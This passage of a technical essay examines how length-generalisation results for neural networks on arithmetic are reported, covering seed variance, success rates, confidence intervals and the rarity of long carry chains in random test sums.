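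The straight-line functions made the largest difference. Without them, networks still fitted the training problems easily but did poorly on 200-bit numbers. A plausible reason is that small inaccuracies accumulate over hundreds or thousands of steps, whereas a value that a straight-line function holds exactly at its limit cannot drift in this way. Delétang and colleagues attribute the slow decline in accuracy they saw at greater lengths to the same accumulation.

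Freivalds and Liepins write in their introduction that all their trained models generalise to inputs 100 times longer with less than 1% error. Their results support this for inputs about ten times longer, but not for inputs 100 times longer. The claim covers five networks, and error is the share of output bits that were wrong. The training inputs had up to 41 symbols, enough for two 20-bit numbers and a multiplication sign. On inputs of 401 symbols, all five networks got at least 99% of the bits right. On inputs of 4,001 symbols, all five got more than 90% right, but only two got more than 99%.

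The networks look less reliable when scored on whole answers rather than on individual bits, because a 4,000-bit answer with 40 wrong bits is still 99% correct. The best of the five networks made at least one error in 19 of 1,024 answers at the greatest length, and the others made more. Most of the five also made a few errors on short problems, sometimes on ones from the training set.

Freivalds and Liepins reported all of this and wrote that they had not yet reached the standard of a true algorithm. They proposed training more networks in the hope of finding a perfect one. This would again mean picking the best of many runs, but with much better odds than the original Neural GPU offered. When they trained that model for comparison, only some runs got 90% of bits correct even at 401 symbols.

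### Counting successes

The alternative to reporting the best run is to report the success rate, as Price and colleagues did for the Neural GPU in 2016. They trained each version of the network with about 15 seeds on each of 13 tasks, or roughly 195 runs per version. A run passed the long test if it got more than 99% of the longer problems right by exact match. These were the shares of runs that passed, for networks with 24 and 128 numbers in each cell:

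| Version of the network | Training problems, 24 | Training problems, 128 | Longer problems, 24 | Longer problems, 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70% | 99% | 41% | 53% |
| No cutoff on internal values | 58% | 99% | 29% | 45% |
| No dropout | 83% | 100% | 35% | 46% |
| One copy of the weights from the start | 67% | 77% | 44% | 62% |
| Noise in the weight updates | 72% | 100% | 43% | 53% |
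| Batch normalisation | 85% | 100% | 26% | 24% |
| Simpler update rule | 20% | 91% | 16% | 18% |

They also trained a larger standard version, with 256 numbers in each cell. Every run passed on the training problems, but still only 53% passed on the longer ones.

Success rates on training problems and longer problems could even move in opposite directions. Batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values to a standard range, raised the small network's pass rate on training problems from 70% to 85% but cut it on longer problems from 41% to 26%. When the larger network started with a single copy of the weights, fewer runs learned the training problems but more passed the long test.

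Price and colleagues noted that most changes raised the success rate by no more than 10 percentage points, too little to detect without this many runs. Even with 195 runs per version, two success rates near 50% must differ by about 10 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The difference between 41% and 43% could therefore easily be due to chance, and the difference between 53% and 62% is borderline.

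These rates are far higher than the roughly 0.5% for long multiplication, probably mainly because of the mix of tasks. Kaiser and Sutskever had found copying so easy that all their networks learned it perfectly, so an average over many tasks can hide large differences between tasks. A rate of 53% could mean that about half the runs passed on each task, or that all the runs passed on seven tasks and none passed on the other six. Price and colleagues don't give separate rates for each task.

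The mix may also explain a disagreement about noise in the weight updates. The noise made almost no difference in their experiments, but it had doubled the number of successes on multiplication alone. They pointed out that the code Kaiser and Sutskever released had this noise turned off, although the 2015 paper calls it important.

Price and colleagues found that the Neural GPU learned a harder task, decimal multiplication, only sporadically from decimal examples. It did much better when they trained it first on binary multiplication, then on base 4, and finally on decimal. They describe these outcomes only as "fails", "struggles" or "works", so readers can see the direction of the effect but not its size.

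Madsen and Johansen (2019), in *Measuring Arithmetic Extrapolation Performance*, proposed the success rate as a standard measure for the Neural Arithmetic Logic Unit, a network layer built to do exact arithmetic on real numbers. Extrapolation here means handling larger numbers than those in training, whereas the Neural GPU had to handle longer ones. The network received 100 numbers and had to add up two overlapping groups of 25, then combine the sums, for example by multiplying them. The training numbers lay between 1 and 2, and the test numbers between 2 and 6.

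A real-number output will almost never match the correct answer to the last decimal place, so exact match can't be used to count successes. Earlier comparisons reported the average squared error of a single run, which is hard to translate into right or wrong. Madsen and Johansen took a perfect solution, shifted its weights by 0.00001, and measured the resulting error. They counted a network as successful if its error on the larger numbers was no greater than that.

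Madsen and Johansen trained each design with 100 seeds. A unit specialised for multiplication succeeded in 31% of runs. The full Neural Arithmetic Logic Unit, which has to learn which operation to use, never succeeded at multiplication and succeeded at addition in only 14% of runs. A plain linear network learned addition every time. Madsen and Johansen wrote that their results do not differ from those of the original paper, which is plausible, since a design that succeeds in 14% of runs can still produce a single good run. They used data from the training range to choose the point in training at which to judge each network, so the test on larger numbers did not affect that choice.

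### How many runs are enough

A success rate from a limited number of runs is an estimate and needs a margin of error. The usual 95% interval is p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed rate and n is the number of runs. This formula is misleading when every run succeeds. For ten successes in ten runs, it gives 100% with a margin of error of zero, even though the true rate could be lower.

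Madsen and Johansen used a method that Edwin Wilson published in 1927. It keeps every true rate p that is compatible with the observed one, meaning every p for which

|p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The margin now depends on the true rate p, so it no longer shrinks to nothing when p̂ is 100%. Squaring both sides and solving for p gives the two ends of the interval:

(p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

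When every run passes, the lower end simplifies to n/(n + z²). For ten runs this is 10/13.84, or 72%. A design that works only 72% of the time would pass all ten runs in about 4% of experiments, so a perfect record doesn't rule out a success rate that low.

The formula gives these intervals for some of the results above:

| Result | Passes | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Improved Neural GPU, 99% of bits right at 401 symbols | 5 of 5 | 57% to 100% |
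| Improved Neural GPU, 99% of bits right at 4,001 symbols | 2 of 5 | 12% to 77% |
| Ten seeds, all successful | 10 of 10 | 72% to 100% |
| Ten seeds, none successful | 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |
| Specialised multiplication unit, larger numbers | 31 of 100 | 23% to 41% |
| Linear network, addition of larger numbers | 100 of 100 | 96% to 100% |
| Stack network, 200-bit addition | 0 of 729 | 0% to 0.5% |

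Five runs are weak evidence of reliability, even when all of them succeed. The stack network's 729 failures are enough to show that it almost never learns 200-bit addition with that training program, though they can't rule out a success rate of 0.5%, roughly that of the Neural GPU on long multiplication.

Success rates from different papers are comparable only if the experiments are alike. *A Primer for Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules* (Mistry, Farrahi and Hare, 2021) reviewed several successors to the Neural Arithmetic Logic Unit and found that papers had set up the same popular experiment in different ways. Their results could not be compared directly, so the primer provided a common benchmark.

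One of the successors they describe restarts with new random weights if its training error stops improving. A single run may then contain several attempts, as in Joulin and Mikolov's addition experiments. Restarting is a legitimate way to raise the success rate because it relies only on training error, but the rate then measures success per run rather than per random start. Restarting also can't help a network that learns the training problems perfectly but fails on harder ones, as nearly half of the largest Neural GPUs did.

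### The seed still matters in newer networks

Later studies found the same dependence on the seed in other designs. Weber, Shekhar and Balasubramanian (2018), in *The Fine Line between Linguistic Generalization and Failure in Seq2Seq-Attention Models*, trained 50 recurrent networks with identical settings and different seeds. The networks had to replace each input symbol with three symbols from that symbol's own set. Training inputs had 5 to 10 symbols, with no repeats.

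All 50 networks scored between 99.7% and 99.9% on new inputs of the same kind, so an ordinary test would have shown almost no difference between them. On inputs of 11 to 15 symbols, their scores ranged from 0.15% to 97.6%, with a mean of 32%.

Weber and colleagues also tested the networks on inputs of normal length that contained repeated symbols. Networks that did well on these tended to do badly on long inputs (the correlation between the two scores was −0.71). Choosing the best of the 50 runs by its score on long inputs would have selected the network with the lowest score on repeated symbols, 46%.

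Transformers show the same variation. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained a 25-million-parameter Transformer on decimal addition with up to 40 digits, and it added 100-digit numbers with more than 98% accuracy. They wrote the digits in reverse order, gave matching digits the same label, and used a position encoding designed for longer inputs.

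The 98% accuracy came from the best of ten runs. All ten had almost no training error and perfect accuracy within the training range, but their accuracy at 100 digits varied widely, with some runs close to zero. Zhou and colleagues used the best of ten runs for their own method and one other in their main comparison with earlier methods, and copied the figures for three more from the original papers. Their method's lead over those three may therefore be partly due to the number of runs. They disclosed the unreliability in the paper's title and reported both the best result and the spread across runs.

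They also separated two effects of the seed by combining three sets of starting weights with five orderings of the training data, for 15 runs in total. Accuracy varied with the order of the data even when the starting weights were the same, but some starting weights did well with almost any order. A model ten times larger was no more consistent. Stronger weight decay, which discourages large weights, slightly raised the chance of a good run.

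In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that a Transformer can handle longer inputs on one task than it was trained on for that task if it also trains on longer examples of a related one. For example, they trained networks to add numbers of up to 16 digits and to do two simpler tasks, adding digits without carrying and marking where carries occur, on numbers of up to 32 digits. These networks could often add numbers of more than 16 digits, which networks trained on addition alone could not do.

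This did not work for every seed. They trained five networks for each group of tasks and plotted all five, with the best in bold, so readers can see the failures as well as the successes. They attribute the differences entirely to the starting weights, because the data were the same each time. Accuracy on additions of 17 to 32 digits also rose and fell during training, while accuracy on shorter ones stayed steady. Zhou and colleagues saw similar swings. When accuracy swings like this, choosing when to stop training can also make the result look better than it is.

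### Why averages mislead when runs split into two groups

The mean and standard deviation over all runs give more information about reliability than the best run alone. They work well as a summary when the scores cluster around a single value, but scores on long inputs often don't. Suppose six out of ten networks get 98% of long additions right and the other four get 2% right. The mean is about 60%, although no network scores anywhere near that. The standard deviation is close to 50 points, so one standard deviation above the mean is more than 100%.

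The standard deviation adds almost no information in such a case. If a share p of the runs score 100% and the rest score 0%, the mean is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which depends only on the mean. The mean is also ambiguous. A mean of 60% could come from ten networks that each score about 60%, or from six that score 100% and four that score 0%. Someone who can test the networks before using them would much prefer the second group.

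In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) measured how often runs split in this way. They trained Transformers of many sizes, using 200 seeds per size for addition and 250 for counting. They trained the addition networks on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, and trained the counting networks on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested them on sequences of 60. At many sizes the scores formed two peaks, one for networks that largely succeeded and one for networks that largely failed. Price and colleagues had seen two peaks in 2016 among 1,121 networks trained on decimal addition, and studies of maze-solving networks found them again in 2026.

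Exact-match scoring could create such a split by itself, because it gives an almost correct answer a zero. To check, Zhao and colleagues also measured how badly the network predicted its worst symbol in each answer, which involves no cutoff. The two peaks remained, most clearly for addition, so strict scoring alone does not explain the split.

They found a similar pattern in a pretrained language model with half a billion parameters. They replaced part of its final layers with random weights and trained it further, in 80 separate runs, on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mixture, some networks scored near zero because they had not learned to answer in the required format, and the others scored at least as well as guessing. This suggests that split outcomes are not limited to small networks doing arithmetic, although the experiment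 did not test extrapolation.

Splits like these can make gradual progress look sudden. In the addition experiments, the most common score jumped at a certain network size. The share of successful runs had been rising more steadily, and the jump came when they began to outnumber the others. Someone who trained one network of each size would probably see a sudden breakthrough, and might see it at a different size with another seed.

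Zhao and colleagues therefore reported the share of runs that succeeded separately from the average score of those runs. They counted a run as successful if its accuracy was above 20% for addition or above 50% for counting. These thresholds are low, but when successful and failed runs have widely separated scores, moving the threshold within the gap changes the count very little.

On the counting task, mean accuracy fell for a while as the networks became wider, then rose again. It fell only because fewer networks succeeded, while the average score of the successful networks rose throughout. Without the separate figures, readers could not have seen that wider networks counted better when they learned the task.

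## Random long inputs and the rare cases they miss

Test scores depend on which long problems researchers choose as well as on which run they report. Researchers usually pick the numbers to add at random, and in a random sum almost every carry stops after a few columns, however long the numbers are. A network that could pass a carry across at most 15 columns would still add more than 98% of random 2,000-bit pairs correctly.

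### How far carries travel in random sums

When two random binary numbers are added, each column holds two random bits. A quarter of the time both bits are 1, and the column produces a carry whether or not one comes in. Another quarter of the time both are 0, and any incoming carry stops there. The other half of the time the bits differ, and any incoming carry passes to the next column.

A carry chain of length k begins with a column that produces a carry, followed by k − 1 columns that pass it on. Izsak and Pippenger (2008), in *Carry Propagation in Multiplication by Constants*, use this definition. The probability that a given block of k columns has this pattern is

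1/4 × (1/2)^(k−1) = 1/2^(k+1)

An n-bit sum has n − k + 1 such blocks, and each chain of length k or more begins with exactly one block of this pattern. The expected number of these chains is therefore

(n − k + 1)/2^(k+1) ≈ n/2^(k+1)

The overlap between blocks doesn't affect the result, because expected values add even when events are not independent. For n = 2,000 and k = 20, the formula gives 1,981/2,097,152, so about one random sum in a thousand contains a chain of 20 or more columns.

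| Chain length | 20-bit sums | 100-bit sums | 2,000-bit sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 190 | 1 in 23 | 62% |
| 15 or more | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 760 | 1 in 33 |
| 20 or more | 1 in 2.1 million | 1 in 26,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 30 or more | Impossible | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 1.1 million |

Each extra column makes a chain about half as common, while doubling the length of the numbers doubles the places where a chain could start. Making the numbers 100 times longer therefore typically lengthens the longest chain by only about seven columns.

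Computer designers worked this out long ago, because the longest chain determines how quickly some parallel adders finish. Izsak and Pippenger trace the question to a 1946 report by Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann, which showed that the longest chain averages at most log₂ n + 1 columns. Knuth (1978) later found that the average is very close to log₂ n − 0.67, or about 10.3 columns for 2,000-bit numbers.

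A carry chain of 10 or 11 columns fits easily into the 20-bit numbers that Kaiser and Sutskever used for training. If the bits in their roughly 200,000 training sums were uniformly random, about 320 sums had a chain of ten or more columns, but only about three had one of 15 or more. The network had therefore been trained on carries as long as those in a typical 2,000-bit sum. Such a sum still tests whether the network can line up bits that are far apart, but it rarely tests a long carry.

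Counting carries is a poor way to find the hard cases. Izsak and Pippenger point out that 0101 + 1111 produces four carries in a row, but these form two chains of two columns each, because the second chain starts at a column with two 1s, which produces a carry whether or not it receives one. About half the columns of a long random sum produce or pass on a carry, so a sum can contain a thousand carries and no long chain.

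Long carry chains are even rarer in decimal. Two random digits add up to 10 or more, producing a carry, 45% of the time, but they add up to exactly 9, which passes on an incoming carry, only 10% of the time. *Analysis of Carries in Signed Digit Expansions* (2015) describes the equivalent pattern for any base. The expected number of chains of length k or more in an n-digit decimal sum is (n − k + 1) × 0.45 × 0.1^(k−1), so only about one random 100-digit sum in 2,300 has a chain of six or more columns.

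### What zero errors in N tests can show

Suppose a network gets a share p of all problems of some kind wrong. The probability that it answers N random ones without error is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A network with a higher error rate would have made at least one mistake more than 95% of the time. After N tests without an error, researchers can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/N, but only for problems drawn in the same way.

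A network that fails on every carry chain of more than 20 columns, but is otherwise perfect, would get about one random 2,000-bit sum in 2,100 wrong. It would complete 100 such sums without an error 95% of the time, 1,000 sums 62% of the time, and 10,000 sums only 1% of the time. The number of sums behind the Neural GPU's perfect score at 2,000 bits is unknown, so that score may or may not rule out such a network. At 100 bits, the same network would complete even 10,000 random sums without an error 83% of the time.

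By the same rule, researchers need about 3,200 random 2,000-bit sums, or 78,000 random 100-bit sums, to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one chain of 20 or more columns. They need more than three million 2,000-bit sums to have the same chance of drawing a chain of 30 or more.

Many recent tests are much smaller. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) trains networks on sums of up to eight digits and tests them on 256 pairs of each length. A perfect score on 256 pairs would show only that the error rate is below about 1.2%. But accuracy fell beyond eight digits, and the errors were common enough for a small sample to reveal them. Cai and colleagues used a fixed set of 1,024 test examples, on which a perfect score would show that the error rate is below about 0.3%.

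*Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) reports exact-match scores for binary sums of 20 to 60 bits, after training on shorter ones. The scores at each length show where accuracy on typical sums begins to fall. But a random 60-bit sum has only about a 1 in 51,000 chance of containing a carry chain of 20 or more columns, so these scores don't show whether a network can handle such a chain.

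Researchers can test every possible input when the numbers are very short, but this soon becomes impractical as the numbers get longer. Zhechev and Walas (2026), in *NCPU*, trained cellular automata with a learned local rule, similar to a Neural GPU's, to add binary numbers. All ten of their 8-bit adders got every bit right on random test inputs. When they retrained two and ran them on all 65,536 pairs of numbers, one made seven errors and the other six. It would take roughly 30,000 random tests to have a 95% chance of finding even one error in such an adder.

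### Structured inputs that broke the Neural GPU

Price and colleagues tested Neural GPUs on structured inputs, problems built to contain a pattern that random sampling rarely produces. On random problems much longer than those in training, their addition networks got every digit right more than 99% of the time. But on sums built to contain long carries, they typically failed once a carry had to travel more than about 20 columns in binary or about 6 in decimal.

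These limits are close to the lengths at which carry chains become very rare in training. Among random 20-digit problems, a chain of 20 binary columns occurs about once in 2.1 million, and a chain of eight decimal columns about once in 1.7 million. This suggests that the networks had learned to handle carries roughly as long as those in their training data, but not carries of any length.

Price and colleagues added problems with long carries to the training data. The resulting networks usually handled carries across 20 columns but not across 30. The training numbers had only 20 digits, so no training example could contain a carry across more than 20 columns. Adding rare cases to the training data can therefore remove failures within the training range without enabling the network to extrapolate beyond it.

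Multiplication networks had a similar weakness. A network with less than 1% error on random 100-digit decimal numbers failed much more often on highly symmetric numbers and on products that required long carries. To test long carries, Price and colleagues used pairs whose product was 10¹⁰⁰ or 10¹⁰⁰ − 1.

They also tested single-digit multiplication with 99 zeros in front of each digit. One network failed on 38 of the 100 possible pairs. It calculated 2 × 2 correctly without the zeros, but with them it put a block of stray digits in the middle of the answer. It still got 3 × 3 and 3 × 5 right with the zeros. A uniformly random 100-digit string begins with 99 zeros about once in 10⁹⁹ draws, so random tests would almost certainly have missed these failures.

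Networks trained from different seeds failed on different padded pairs, and averaging their outputs removed these errors. Averaging did not help with long carries, because every network failed on them. The padding errors probably came from chance differences between training runs, while the carry errors reflect something missing from every network's training.

### How far 1,121 networks could carry

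Price and colleagues trained a decimal addition network from 1,121 different seeds and measured the carry length at which each trained network's error rate passed 50%. A few seeds did much better than the rest, as in Kaiser and Sutskever's search.

| Share of networks | Carry length at which half the answers were wrong |
|---|---|
| 94% | 7 to 9 digits |
| About 5% | At least 33 digits |
| 1% | At least 52 digits |
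| Best network | 112 digits |

The last three rows overlap because the networks that reached 52 digits are among those that reached 33. Almost no networks fell between 9 and 33 digits.

Random tests would barely have distinguished these networks. About one in 24,000 random 100-digit decimal sums contains a chain of seven or more columns, and about one in 24 million contains a chain of ten or more. If the networks were otherwise perfect, one that failed at nine digits would score almost the same as one that worked up to 112. Someone who picked the best of the 1,121 networks by its score on random sums would have about a 94% chance of picking one that failed at nine digits or fewer.

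The results are good evidence that a network can learn to pass carries further than the 20 digits of the training problems, since about 5% of the networks did. They are also evidence that training does not reliably produce such networks, and even the best network's results did not show that it was always correct.

Price and colleagues noted that the successful networks seemed to follow a power law, in which the share of networks reaching length L is proportional to L^(−a) for some constant a. From this they roughly estimated that finding a network that could carry across 1,000 digits would take 200 million trials. They did not describe the fit, but the published percentages allow a check. If 5% of networks reach 33 digits and 1% reach 52, then

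a = ln(5) / ln(52/33) ≈ 3.54

and the share that reaches 1,000 digits is

0.01 × (52/1,000)^3.54 ≈ 0.00000029

That is one network in about 3.5 million, so the estimate falls by a factor of nearly 60. Other choices of points give different answers:

| Points used for the power law | Trials needed for 1,000 digits |
|---|---|
| 5% at 33 digits, 1% at 52 | 3.5 million |
| 5.5% at 33 digits, 1% at 52 | 6.5 million |
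| 5% at 33 digits, one network in 1,121 at 112 | 1.5 million |

Starting from 1% at 52 digits, *a* would have to be about 4.9 to give 200 million. Small differences in the fit change this estimate a lot, because the 1% figure represents only about 11 networks and the estimate extends the curve to almost nine times the longest carry that any network handled.

The curve might not be a power law. If the share fell by a factor of five for every 19 extra digits, as it did between 33 and 52, reaching 1,000 digits would take about 10³⁷ trials. Under that assumption, the chance of any network reaching 112 digits would have been only about 7%, so the data are weak evidence for the power law. Price and colleagues concluded that training more networks was not a promising way to find one that generalises this far, and all of these estimates support that conclusion.

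### When random inputs are a fair test

Random inputs are a fair test when a typical problem is about as demanding as the hardest one. This is true of running parity, in which the network reads a string of bits and outputs after each one whether the number of 1s so far is odd. Changing any bit flips every answer from that point on, so the last answer for a random 2,000-bit string depends on all 2,000 bits. A network that used only the most recent 20 bits would get about half of its answers wrong after the first 20. When a network adds two random binary numbers, however, about half of the columns produce a carry or stop one regardless of what came before, so the network seldom needs information from distant columns.

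Random strings are also a fair test of copying. Each output symbol depends on one input symbol, so the main difficulty is keeping the right place. If the network skips or repeats an item, everything after it shifts, which is obvious in a random string. A network that finds its place by content could still make mistakes on an unusual string with repeated stretches, because identical stretches are easy to confuse.

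Kaiser and Sutskever tested counting by having the network sort a string of bits, so that it had to output the right number of 0s followed by the right number of 1s. A random 4,000-bit string has 2,000 ones on average, with a standard deviation of about 32, so practically every random test has between 1,850 and 2,150 ones. A perfect score shows that the network counts precisely in that range, but provides no direct evidence about a string with ten ones.

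Random pairs are also a weak test of whether a network can compare numbers. Two random four-digit numbers start with different digits eight times out of nine, so a network can usually pick the larger from the first digit alone. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) avoids this by drawing equal numbers of pairs from five groups, with zero to four leading digits forced to match. The same approach works for carry chains, and researchers have applied it to mazes with unusual structure.

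In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked language models from 2025, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to add random decimal numbers and write only the answer. They used 100 problems for each length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy dropped well below 100% as the numbers got longer, except when Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code.

Two kinds of mistake accounted for 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 63% of GPT-5's and 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The first was shifting one number sideways relative to the other. The second, which Bie and colleagues call a close carry error, was carrying from a column that summed to 9 or failing to carry from one that summed to 10.

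Close carry errors were largely consistent with a fixed chance p of failure at each such column, which gives a (1 − p)^m chance of getting m of them right. About 19% of the columns in a random sum add up to 9 or 10, whether or not a carry comes in, so a 100-digit sum has about 19 opportunities for this mistake. Random tests therefore expose it easily, but they would miss a network's failures if it handled every short chain perfectly and failed only on long ones.

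### Recent tests by carry length

Several newer studies have built test sets in which long carry chains are as common as short ones. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues first trained Transformers on correct sums of up to ten digits. Each network then answered slightly longer problems and trained on its own answers, for ten rounds, up to 19 digits. Because random 20-digit sums almost never contain long carry chains, the researchers built a test set with at least 500 examples for each maximum chain length.

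The networks were nearly perfect at every chain length up to 20 when they wrote the lowest digit first. When they wrote the digits in the usual order, accuracy fell to 80% on chains that crossed all 20 columns. In the usual order, a network has to predict the first digit of the answer before writing any of the lower ones, whereas starting with the lowest digit lets it use each digit it writes to work out the next carry.

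Long chains of carries can also cause errors when the test numbers have no more digits than the training numbers. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023), by Quirke and Barez, describes a one-layer network that had difficulty with carries that cascade through several columns. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024), by Quirke, Neo and Barez, reports that this network was about 99% accurate but output 901 instead of 1,001 for 555 + 446.

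The later study used larger networks and added many problems with long cascades to the training data. It tested each network on a million questions, and 29 of the 46 made fewer than ten errors. Some of the accurate networks could solve sums such as 555555555 + 444444448, in which a carry from the last column crosses all the others. But each network was tested on numbers of the same length as those it had trained on, so the result does not contradict what Price and colleagues found when they added long carries to the training data.

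Kim and No (2026), in *The Confidence Shortcut*, separated chain length from number length most cleanly by training and testing only on 32-digit numbers. They used masked diffusion models, which start with a blank answer and can fill in its digits in any order, usually starting with the digit they predict with the highest confidence. They compared standard training with two methods, PUMA and PAPL, that concentrate training on predictions that are already easy for the model.

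They tested each model on 10,000 ordinary sums and on 500 sums for each minimum chain length, counting only the columns that pass a carry along. The scores are the percentages of sums answered entirely correctly:

| Test sums | Standard training | PUMA | PAPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random sums | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Chains of 4 or more | 99.8% | 86.8% | 91.4% |
| Chains of 12 or more | 99.6% | 86.4% | 61.8% |
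| Chains of 20 or more | 98.4% | 82.6% | 46.2% |
| Chains of 28 or more | 99.2% | 90.8% | 2.6% |

The three models perform almost identically on ordinary sums, but the PAPL model fails nearly every time on the longest carry chains. Kim and No explain why the ordinary test misses this. If a model works out each carry from only the w columns below it, it lacks the information it needs only when each of those columns adds up to 9. For random digits, this has a probability of 10^(−w), or one digit in a million when w is 6.

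The errors fit this explanation. In the standard and PUMA models, every error examined on long chains was in the column just above the chain, where the model had guessed the incoming carry from that column's own digits. When the models had to fill in the lowest digit first, the standard and PUMA models solved every test sum, but the PAPL model still got only 3% of the longest chains right. The order in which the digits were filled in accounts for PUMA's failures, while PAPL's training had left its model unable to handle long chains in either order.

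LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model with eight billion parameters, had a milder version of the problem. It failed on 8.5% of 200 sums with chains of 28 columns, but on none of the same sums when it filled in the lowest digit first. By the 3/N rule, 200 correct answers put its error rate on such sums below about 1.5% when it works in that order.

Carry chains also affect how much training data a network needs. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026) trained Transformers to halve even numbers and to compute 3n + 1 for odd ones, with numbers written in different bases. In base 6, the carry out of a column when computing 3n + 1 never depends on the carry coming in, so chains cannot form. In base 8, it can depend on the incoming carry when the column's digit is 2 or 5.

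Networks needed about 400 different training numbers to reach 90% accuracy on unseen numbers in base 6 and about 6,000 in base 8, even though numbers are longer in base 6. Gomezjurado Gonzalez had predicted this order before training. For networks with slightly too little data in bases 8 and 16, accuracy on odd numbers fell as the longest run of carry-sensitive digits grew. The second analysis was not planned, but it agrees with the other evidence that networks learn long runs last.

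Zhechev and Walas measured how the length of a carry chain affected settling time rather than accuracy. In their adders, an output bit with no incoming carry settled after 6 to 9 steps, while one at the end of an eight-column chain took 33 to 35. Each extra column added about 3.5 steps, as one would expect if the carry moves through the grid one column at a time.

But a longer chain of carries does not always make a sum harder. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested three versions of Olmo-3, a language model with seven billion parameters, on sums of two, four and six digits. Accuracy was highest, at 97% to 100%, on problems in which a carry crossed every column, and lowest, at 66% to 74%, on problems whose digits suggested a long chain but did not form one.

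One possible reason is that long carry chains built by a simple rule can look alike or repeat examples from training. Dalton searched the model's public post-training data for the four-digit test problems and found just one, 9999 + 1. A model that had only learned to recognise sums like that could score highly on a test set made up of them. A fair test needs long chains that start and stop in different places and contain varied digits, and near misses in which the carry stops early.

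## The choice of test length and error measure

A network's score also depends on how long the test problems are. The stack network that Kaiser and Sutskever tested looks perfect on 25-bit problems but useless on 200-bit ones.

Researchers seem to have chosen most test lengths for convenience. Kaiser and Sutskever stopped near 2,000 bits because their program couldn't handle much longer numbers. Grefenstette and colleagues went up to twice the longest training length, and Dehghani and colleagues tested at ten times the training length. Researchers still use round multiples. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) report accuracy at twice the longest training length on tasks that involve remainders. They rescale it so that 0 is the accuracy expected from guessing, which makes the tasks easier to compare because a guess is right half the time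 for remainders after division by 2 but only one time in 75 after division by 75.

A network's breaking point is the length at which its accuracy falls below some stated level. A perfect score at the longest tested length shows only that the breaking point is longer than that, and a very low score only that it is shorter. Many of the networks in the study by Ebrahimi and colleagues scored close to 0, so their scores don't show whether they failed one symbol past the training range or just before the test length.

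If two networks both get full marks on a test, it can't show which is better. Researchers studying easy-to-hard generalization later lengthened one of their tests, on running parity, from 44 bits to 512.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose a network gets each output symbol wrong with probability e, independently of the others. An answer of n symbols is entirely correct only if all n symbols are, so the exact-match score is

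(1 − e)^n

The longest answer to a 20-bit addition has 21 symbols. With e = 0.0001, the network gets 99.8% of answers of that length right. In a test of 100 such sums, it would make no mistakes 81% of the time. At 2,000 symbols, the same network gets about 82% of answers right.

Setting (1 − e)^n equal to a chosen score s and solving for n gives the breaking point:

n = ln(s) / ln(1 − e) ≈ ln(1/s) / e

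For s = 50%, this is about 0.69/e, so halving the error rate doubles the length a network can handle. The table shows exact-match scores for four error rates.

| Error rate per symbol | 21 symbols | 100 symbols | 200 symbols | 2,000 symbols | 20,000 symbols | Length at which half the answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81% | 37% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 82% | 14% | 0% | 693 |
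| 0.01% | 99.8% | 99% | 98% | 82% | 14% | 6,931 |
| 0.001% | 99.98% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98% | 82% | 69,314 |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, apply the same formula to language models carrying out long tasks, with steps in place of symbols. They call the result the horizon length and usually set s to 50%.

Using the formula to extend results beyond the longest test assumes that the error rate per bit stays the same at every length, but in practice it often rises. For example, if a network added 100 random 2,000-bit pairs without a mistake, the 3/N rule would put its error rate per bit below about 0.0015%. If that rate held for longer numbers, the network would still get at least half its sums right at 46,000 bits.

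### Scores per symbol

Per-symbol accuracy can make a failing network look good. If a network gets 99% of symbols right in 100-symbol answers, and its errors are independent, only about 37% of its answers will be entirely correct.

Two of the improved Neural GPUs of Freivalds and Liepins got more than 99% of bits right on 4,000-bit answers, but networks with such a score can differ greatly in how many whole answers they get right. If bit errors are independent, a network with an error rate of just under 1% would almost never get a whole answer right, while the best network's 19 wrong answers out of 1,024 correspond to about one wrong bit in 210,000.

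Scores per symbol also need a comparison with guessing. A random guess is right half the time for bits and a tenth of the time for decimal digits. When Dehghani and colleagues tested models on addition at length 400, the LSTM got 8% of the digits right and the ordinary Transformer got 7%, no better than guessing. The Universal Transformer did clearly better, with 34% of the digits right, but it got only 2% of the sums entirely right.

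Its copying results show that errors aren't always independent. With 91% of symbols right, independent errors would have left practically no perfect copies of 400-symbol strings, yet 35% were perfect, so the errors must have been clustered. The wrong symbols were all in the other 65% of strings, which had an average of about 55 each. A single slip, such as skipping or repeating a symbol, can produce such a cluster.

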